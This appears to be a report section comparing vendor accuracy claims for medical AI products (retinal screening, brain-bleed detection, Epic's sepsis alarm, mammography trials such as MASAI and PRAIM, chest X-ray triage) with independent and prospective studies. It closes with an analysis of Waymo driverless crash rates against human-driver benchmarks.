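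### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Screening programmes photograph the retina every year or two and refer patients with serious damage to a hospital. The photographs are fairly standard and programmes take millions of them, so reading them was one of the first jobs companies tried to automate. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, Google reported in 2016 that its system detected retinopathy needing referral with a sensitivity above 96 percent and a specificity above 93 percent.

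*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems from five companies on photographs from about 24,000 US military veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0 to 85.9 percent and specificity from 60.4 to 83.7 percent. Most systems did no better than the people who normally graded the photographs, though two had higher sensitivity.

Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, point out that these results were worse than the vendors' own and regret that the vendors had insisted on anonymity. Because the systems were not named, a hospital could learn from the study that one of them missed half the patients who needed a referral, but not whether that was the system it had bought.

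Several of the same researchers took part in a larger test in England. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, names every product tested. The test used photographs from all the screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, about 200,000 visits by 126,000 people. The patients were 32 percent white, 39 percent South Asian and 17 percent Black. No company had trained its software on these photographs, and none saw the human grades. The software ran on the researchers' secure server. Public bodies and charities paid for the work.

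The plan was to use the software for triage. People would grade only the photographs that it flagged.

| Product | Sensitivity, all referable disease | Specificity | Sensitivity, most severe disease | Visits flagged for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 60.2% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 39.9% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
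| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 56.0% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 97.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 97.7% | 32.7% |

Some of the spread reflects where each company set its threshold. NEC's product caught nearly every case because it flagged nearly three quarters of all visits. But EyeArt beat EyeCheckup AI on both sensitivity and specificity, and Remidio's product had about the same sensitivity as DRISTi with a specificity 25 points higher. Thresholds can't explain those gaps, so these products differ in quality, at least on these patients.

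England requires its human graders to achieve more than 85 percent sensitivity and more than 80 percent specificity for referable disease. Six of the eight products met the sensitivity standard, and only Remidio's met both. The specificity standard is too strict for triage, because a false alarm means a few minutes of extra work for a grader, not a hospital appointment. Most of the missed cases involved mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina, on which human graders often disagree too. Among 18,887 referable cases in people with good eyesight, each product missed between five and 24 that led to an urgent referral.

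Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did as well as or better than the first human grader on moderate-to-severe and the most severe disease. That conclusion depends on how one measures the graders' performance. First graders marked 95.8 percent of the most severe cases as needing referral, and every product matched or beat that. But the software only had to flag some sign of retinopathy, or a photograph it could not assess. First graders recorded some retinopathy in 98.4 percent of the same cases, and only three products exceeded that. The second comparison seems fairer for triage, because any retinopathy is enough for a first grader to pass a case on.

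The comparison also favours the graders, however. When the first grader to read a patient's images sees no retinopathy, a colleague checks only one case in ten, so most of the first grader's oversights count as correct. The differences are small enough that this could reverse some of them. The safest reading is probably "about as good as a first human grader at spotting serious disease".

Age affected the results more than ethnicity did. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2 percent in people under 30 and 76.2 percent in those over 75, who more often have cataracts that blur the photograph. Human graders also missed more disease in older patients. For the two most serious grades, sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Ethnic differences were larger when milder referable disease was included. DRISTi's sensitivity, for example, was 91.0 percent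 for white patients and 83.9 percent for Black patients.

EyeArt shows how a company's figure and an outsider's can differ without either being wrong. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) reported that version 2.0 had a sensitivity of 91.3 percent and a specificity of 91.1 percent on 101,710 patient visits to US clinics. Most of the researchers worked for Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt. In London, version 3.0.0 had a higher sensitivity, 98.2 percent, but a much lower specificity, 60.2 percent. The US test measured detection of more than mild retinopathy, while the London test counted an alarm for any retinopathy. A British buyer who planned staffing around the 91.1 percent figure would have hired too few graders.

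Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies, but 17 did not take part, including Google and Digital Diagnostics. Digital Diagnostics' product was the first that US regulators allowed to diagnose retinopathy without a doctor. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that some companies feared poor results, though companies may stay away for many reasons. If some did fear poor results, the eight that took part are better than average, so the market as a whole is worse than the table suggests.

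### Bleeding in the brain

Hospitals use software to flag head scans that show bleeding, so that a radiologist can read them first. *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI* describes two outside tests of products from the same vendor. Willemink wrote it for Segmed, which supplies medical images to AI developers and so benefits if they decide they need more varied data.

The larger test, by Chavoshi and colleagues in 2025, covered 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals in one American health system. The software's specificity was 97.6 percent. It reliably detected large, fresh bleeds but missed many that were small, old or confined to one part of the brain. Its sensitivity among outpatients was 72.2 percent. An average over all patients would not show this weakness if most of the bleeds came from the emergency department.

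Willemink suspects that the developer trained the software mainly on emergency cases, but outsiders cannot check this because the company has not disclosed its training data. The reference standard may also contain errors. A language model extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and people checked some of them. If the radiologist missed a bleed, the scan would count as healthy.

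In the other test, Savage and colleagues (2024) looked at 9,954 scans at a single centre. Radiologists were right about bleeding in 99.5 percent of cases without the software and 99.2 percent with it. Accuracy was therefore lower with the software, but only by three scans in a thousand, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. The software did not speed up reports either. Even accurate software can do little to improve the results of radiologists who are right so often.

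### Epic's sepsis alarm

The problem also affects products that don't use images. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, offers them a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 for the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

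At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the program would have raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients and still missed two thirds of those who developed sepsis. Only 12 percent of the alarms were right. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the program identified 183, or 7 percent, who had not received antibiotics promptly and whom an alarm could have helped most.

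Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the program. That is a fair criticism of Michigan's setup, but it also implies that Epic's published figure did not describe what a hospital would get on the first day. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and made the program rely less on orders for antibiotics, which suggest that a doctor already suspects an infection. It also began recommending that hospitals train the program on their own patients before using it.

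Training a product on local patients is a sensible remedy when its accuracy drops at a new site. Each hospital then has its own version, so no single accuracy figure can apply to every hospital, and each has to measure the accuracy of its version.

### What stored scans cannot show

In every test on stored scans, the correct answer is uncertain for some patients. Suppose the software flags a mammogram that the radiologists cleared at the time. Nobody did a biopsy, so the testers can only check whether doctors later found a cancer. If they didn't, the alarm counts as false, though the software may have spotted a very slow-growing tumour. The Sloan Kettering researchers counted a woman as healthy if she had no cancer diagnosis for at least 18 months. With a longer follow-up, some of the software's false alarms would probably count as correct, and some of the radiologists' correct decisions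 would count as misses.

Testing software by itself on stored scans also can't show the mistakes radiologists make when they use it. Sarah Eskreis-Winkler, who presented the Sloan Kettering results, said that testing the software alone is very easy, but that a radiologist's decision to accept its advice is "more in the psychological domain". A radiologist may ignore a correct warning after a run of false ones, or overlook a bleed because the software didn't flag it.

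A more accurate reading does not always help the patient, either. Navarro-Ballester notes that finding more disease improves care only if it changes what doctors do, and that few studies measure this. Finding an extra cancer at screening could save a life, or it could lead to surgery for a tumour that would never have caused harm. The two kinds of cancer look the same on an archived scan, and detecting either one raises the software's sensitivity. Researchers can tell them apart only by using the software on living patients and following what happens to them, as the later screening trials did.

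## Medical imaging AI measured in live use

In a prospective study, a clinic uses the product on patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet, and researchers follow what happens. They measure how the product performs with real staff and patients, so a nurse's blurred photographs affect the result. If the software flags a scan that looked healthy to the radiologist, a doctor can investigate to find out which was right. In a randomised trial, chance also decides which patients get the software, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

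Cancers that screening misses can turn up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening examination found nothing and before the next one is due. Counting interval cancers takes about two years, but the count is more informative than the number of cancers found, which can include harmless tumours.

### Computer-aided mammography

American hospitals bought an earlier generation of mammography software before anyone had tested it this way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to check, in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002. Radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of American screening mammograms in 2001, and on 74 percent of those in Medicare by 2008. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and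 Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put its cost at more than $400 million a year. Early evidence for it came from laboratory studies that measured how often the programs marked the cancers on selected mammograms.

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of computer-aided detection software for mammograms in ordinary practice, funded by public agencies and the American Cancer Society. They followed 43 facilities, seven of which began using the software during the study. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with the software, radiologists recalled 32 percent more women for further tests and 20 percent more women had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in early detection. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every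 real cancer the software marked.

The seven facilities were a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the software. Lehman and colleagues addressed both limitations by studying 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with it and 87.3 percent without it, and specificity was almost identical. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

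Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3 percent) than without it (89.6 percent). Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, but they cite research in which radiologists were more likely to pass over a visible lesion that the software had not marked.

A randomised trial in England had meanwhile produced a better result. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it found 199, though the single reader recalled slightly more women. Two readers normally find more small cancers than one, so the software apparently helped. This is hard to reconcile with the American studies, but readers in a trial may pay more attention to the software's marks than radiologists do after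 years of dismissing thousands of false ones.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, and getting a result can take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Google's software could in principle give a result in ten minutes with more than 90 percent accuracy, which its researchers called "human specialist level".

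For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), Google researchers watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, so the software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the delay. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

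Google published these problems itself and changed the procedure. Eye specialists began reviewing unreadable images alongside the patient's records, so the clinic no longer automatically referred every patient who had one (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The accuracy results from Thailand were much more favourable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The software gave its result on the spot, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image as a precaution. Both were scored against the judgements of other retina specialists. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4 percent and the regional specialists' was 84.8 percent, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 95.4 percent for the software and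 95.5 percent for the specialists.

Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study, so it is not independent, but it supports the "human specialist level" claim under working conditions. The earlier findings still stand, because a clinic can have delays even when its software reads photographs as well as a specialist does. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

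Google checked the software again after it had gone into wide use in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a random sample of 4,537 of more than 600,000 patients. For severe or worse retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0 percent and specificity was 96.4 percent. The software classed the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, so none of those patients got an all-clear. Many of the researchers work for Google, but random sampling after deployment is a good method, and few companies have published similar studies.

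### The Swedish breast screening trial

The strongest evidence for any imaging product comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of ScreenPoint Medical's mammography software, Transpara, which Memorial Sloan Kettering also tested on stored scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 Swedish women in equal proportions to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial.

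Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers published the results in three stages. In 2023, they reported that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, this difference just missed statistical significance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported on cancer detection in the trial. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

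| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading work. The trial's main purpose was to check that the reduced workload did not lead to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 percent or more. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

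Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in landmark trial* repeats ScreenPoint's statement that its product contributed to a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers and a 27 percent reduction in aggressive ones. Both percentages match the trial's counts, but the first difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The second compares 43 aggressive cancers with 59, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The trial shows that interval cancers did not rise much, but it does not establish that they fell.

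The gain in sensitivity is significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11, from 93 to 82. If interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been diagnosed after the two-year follow-up, or never.

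*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, interprets the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but the next screening round should be a better test. If AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in those women next time.

### The German study

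PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, was more than four times as large as MASAI but had a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the study's 119 radiologists read each examination, and in the AI group at least one of the two used software from the Berlin company Vara.

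Vara's software tags mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal. It also has a "safety net" for those it classifies as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads these unaided, and if he or she judges one normal, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious area.

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one, so women were not randomly assigned to groups. The radiologists could also see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the difficult ones, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left more cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and adjust for which pair of radiologists read each examination and how the software tagged it.

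| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted figures show 17.6 percent more cancers found (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8) and no significant change in recalls. The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment method was right. The researchers tested the method with a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the method is sound, and found an effect of only 0.8 percent. But the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

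A simpler count also suggests the gain is real. Radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, which is most of the adjusted difference. The researchers say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

The benefit to the women is less certain. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not statistically significant. Lehman and colleagues had found the same shift towards in situ cancers with the older software. Eisemann and colleagues left the analysis of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, to a follow-up after two to three years.

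PRAIM is not an independent measurement, because Vara employees were among the researchers and the company monitored its software during the study. However, the team published anonymised data for individual women, so other statisticians can try a different adjustment. Google did not release equivalent data for its 2020 claim about stored mammograms.

### Reading with AI and reading by AI

MASAI supports the claim that radiologists who use Transpara find more cancers with less work, and PRAIM supports the claim that radiologists who use Vara find more cancers. Neither study supports a claim that software reads mammograms better than radiologists, because at least one radiologist looked at every examination in both. Lead author Jessie Gommers said in the announcement of MASAI's full results, quoted by AJMC, that the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists.

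Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57 percent of examinations that the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, published in March 2026, tested a similar approach in practice, using a product that cleared some examinations by itself. IntuitionLabs' *AI Radiology Accuracy* (2026) reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, and the trial did not meet the limit its researchers had set for recalls.

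The best evidence for software reading mammograms by itself comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish prospective study from 2023. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone did about as well as two radiologists. However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations above the software's threshold went to a conference of radiologists, so "AI alone" meant that the software chose which mammograms they would discuss.

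The difference can be much larger for other scans. IntuitionLabs describes a prospective study in Moscow that compared three commercial products for detecting bleeding in the brain with radiologists who could see the products' results. On 3,409 scans, the software raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists raised four. The radiologists caught all 45 bleeds that the software missed, but they missed 12 others, apparently because they overlooked or overruled the software's correct warnings.

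### Faster reports without earlier diagnoses

Software can also work as intended without changing anything for the patient. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital groups, tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue leads to earlier diagnosis of lung cancer. According to the trial's ISRCTN registration, the qXR software would read every X-ray in both arms of the trial, and only the timing of its results would differ. The trial therefore could not show whether qXR helps radiologists spot more cancers.

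The trial included 93,326 X-rays, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients.

| Median time | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray to radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| X-ray to CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| X-ray to cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The two-day difference in time to diagnosis was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* reports no significant difference in time to treatment or cancer stage either. The software saved 13 hours in a process that takes more than six weeks, so it could have made little difference unless hospitals had also shortened the other waits. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advise against using AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that family doctors request.

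Interim results from the same trial had looked better. AuntMinnieEurope's *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing* reported a statistically significant reduction in the median time to a CT scan, from 32 days to 27, but the effect was gone by the end of the trial.

### After a software update

Companies update their products during the years a trial takes. Vara's software went through ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the underlying AI models, so the published result is an average over several versions. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a 2026 study of stored mammograms, compared that version with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers,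 which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, the share stayed at about 45 percent. The update seems to have helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

An update at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center had a less welcome effect. The hospital runs software on lung scans to measure calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease risk. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 under an FDA arrangement that lets companies make pre-approved changes, and promoted the new version for "enhanced diagnostic performance". Radiologists noticed that the scores had changed and ran both versions on 110 patients. In *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, Carey reports what the radiologists presented at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America.

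The new version found eight of ten known stents (small tubes that hold an artery open), while the old version found none, so part of the vendor's claim was right. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen patients dropped from moderate to minimal calcium, and one from severe to minimal. A doctor who saw only the new scores might not offer these patients preventive treatment.

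The comparison shows that the versions disagree, but it is weaker evidence about which one is right, because the radiologists' preference for the old scores in most cases was a subjective judgement. They stopped relying on the new version, but the hospital could not simply switch back and was still discussing with the vendor what to do.

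## Crash records of driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance. Nobody has run a randomized trial comparing the two in city traffic, so the evidence comes from crash records, which people and companies file under different rules.

### What a crash rate measures

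A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, usually the miles driven. Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Two rates are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of a crash and on driving on similar roads.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that crash records are hard to compare mainly because driverless car companies report far more of their crashes than human drivers do. Drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures somebody or causes damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Many don't report it even then, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. A driverless car company has more reason to report, because hiding a crash from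 regulators could put it out of business. Its cars also carry expensive sensors on the outside, so a light bump can push the damage over the threshold.

Comparisons with human drivers also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo notes on its safety page that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's fleet record lists each of its own cars that crashed, so the vehicle rate is the right comparison. Using the crash rate instead would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

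### The federal crash-reporting order

The only national list of driverless car crashes comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls.

At first the order covered any physical contact, so one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum amounts of property damage, which brought the order closer to the rules for human drivers. The amendment did not address crashes that people fail to report, and the order still does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

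### Waymo's claim and its benchmark

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes each reduction in crashes as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, so readers can estimate the crash counts.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
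| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The expected crash numbers come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then weights each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, so a district with a tenth of those miles gets a tenth of the weight in the human crash rate. This weighting makes a large difference in cities where the centre is more dangerous than the suburbs.

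For crashes with any injury, Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32 percent that drivers do not report. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

Three crashes is a small count, with a 95 percent Poisson interval of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious-injury crashes could be from 85 to 99 percent. The count could also be too low, because Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records a serious injury or a death, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. But even if the true count were six, the reduction would be about 90 percent.

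The method comes from papers by Waymo's own researchers. One of these, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In Waymo's current figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes of that type where human drivers would have had 404.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo to study insurance claims, which do not depend on anyone calling the police. Another paper by Jang, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), gives the results for 25.3 million miles. Other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries, 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human-driven cars in the same areas. Because there were only two injury claims, where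 human drivers would have had about 25, the true reduction could be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent. Liability claims also leave out most crashes that the other driver caused, so these percentages cover a narrower set of crashes than Waymo's crash rates do.

### The Insurance Institute's count

In July 2026 IIHS published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison it had funded itself. The paper uses a subset of the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024.

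| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports in the federal files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo's cars | 89 |
| Those with no human driver in the car | 64 |

The fourth step took the most judgement. The three researchers read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They treated a deployed airbag as enough for a yes, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree on each answer, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They judged 80 crashes police-reportable and 79 "maybe", and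 counted both groups, which made up 22 percent of the 736 crashes.

The figures for human drivers came from police-reported crashes in Arizona, California and Texas and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas. They excluded freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles, millions | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
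|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The margin of error for a Poisson count is roughly twice its square root, so 64 crashes could easily have been 48 or 80. The published interval puts Waymo's crash rate 60 to 75 percent below the human rate. The difference in San Francisco is barely statistically significant, with an interval of about 4 to 58 percent below the human rate. The two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether Waymo's rate there is higher or lower, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

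The overall figure is slightly off because Phoenix accounted for more than half of Waymo's miles but well under half of the human miles. If people had driven the same number of miles as Waymo in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate is 67 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 68 percent.

The sorting creates more doubt than chance does. Waymo reported 372 driverless crashes in this period, or 7.4 per million miles, so without sorting its cars would appear to crash almost twice as often as people. But the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 140 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

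There are two ways to estimate how far off Teoh and colleagues might have been. The first uses their own check of which reports mentioned the police: 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42 percent of those they had judged possibly reportable and 16 percent of those they had rejected. They take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high, but they rejected so many crashes that even 16 percent of them is a large number. If these shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting every crash with police involvement would give about 82 instead of 64. For the second, Jang had a language model apply a written version of the reasonable-person test to a similar set of crashes. It classed 26.8 percent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent for Teoh and colleagues. Raising Waymo's count in that proportion gives 79. With either estimate, Waymo's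 rate is still about 60 percent below the human one.

Teoh and Kidd's study is an outside re-analysis of company data, since Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. Waymo would break a federal order by hiding a crash, but no law required it to supply the mileage figures. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such comparisons. According to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own analyses.

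### Why San Francisco looks different

Waymo claims that its cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The IIHS figures for the city work out to 76 percent fewer injury crashes and 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes overall. Most of the difference comes from the estimates of how often people crash, which the table gives as injury crashes per million miles. The middle column applies Waymo's correction for unreported crashes to the IIHS rates.

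| Area | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks are almost identical once both include unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high as IIHS's, probably because they cover different areas. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, and Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the districts where they drove most.

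IIHS therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Its human crash rate there may also be too low because the federal mileage estimate for the area jumped by 29 percent in 2024, the year of most of Waymo's driving. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. Streetsblog USA suggests that the city result may just reflect inconsistent ideas of which crashes are reportable. Outsiders could check how much of Waymo's 90 percent figure depends on its weighting, because the company publishes the mileage and crash counts for each small area.

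Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers even if Waymo's benchmark is set aside and the figures least favourable to the company are used. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, including minor injuries that people often do not report. The uncorrected IIHS rate for human drivers in the four cities is 1.49. Waymo's rate is 55 percent lower, though the two rates cover different periods.

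### Which crashes are rarer

In the IIHS study, other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, a rate 40 percent below that for human-driven cars. The interval around that estimate runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. Driverless cars are commonly suspected of braking unexpectedly and getting hit from behind, and the study shows only that this problem is probably not large. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, 91 percent below the human rate.

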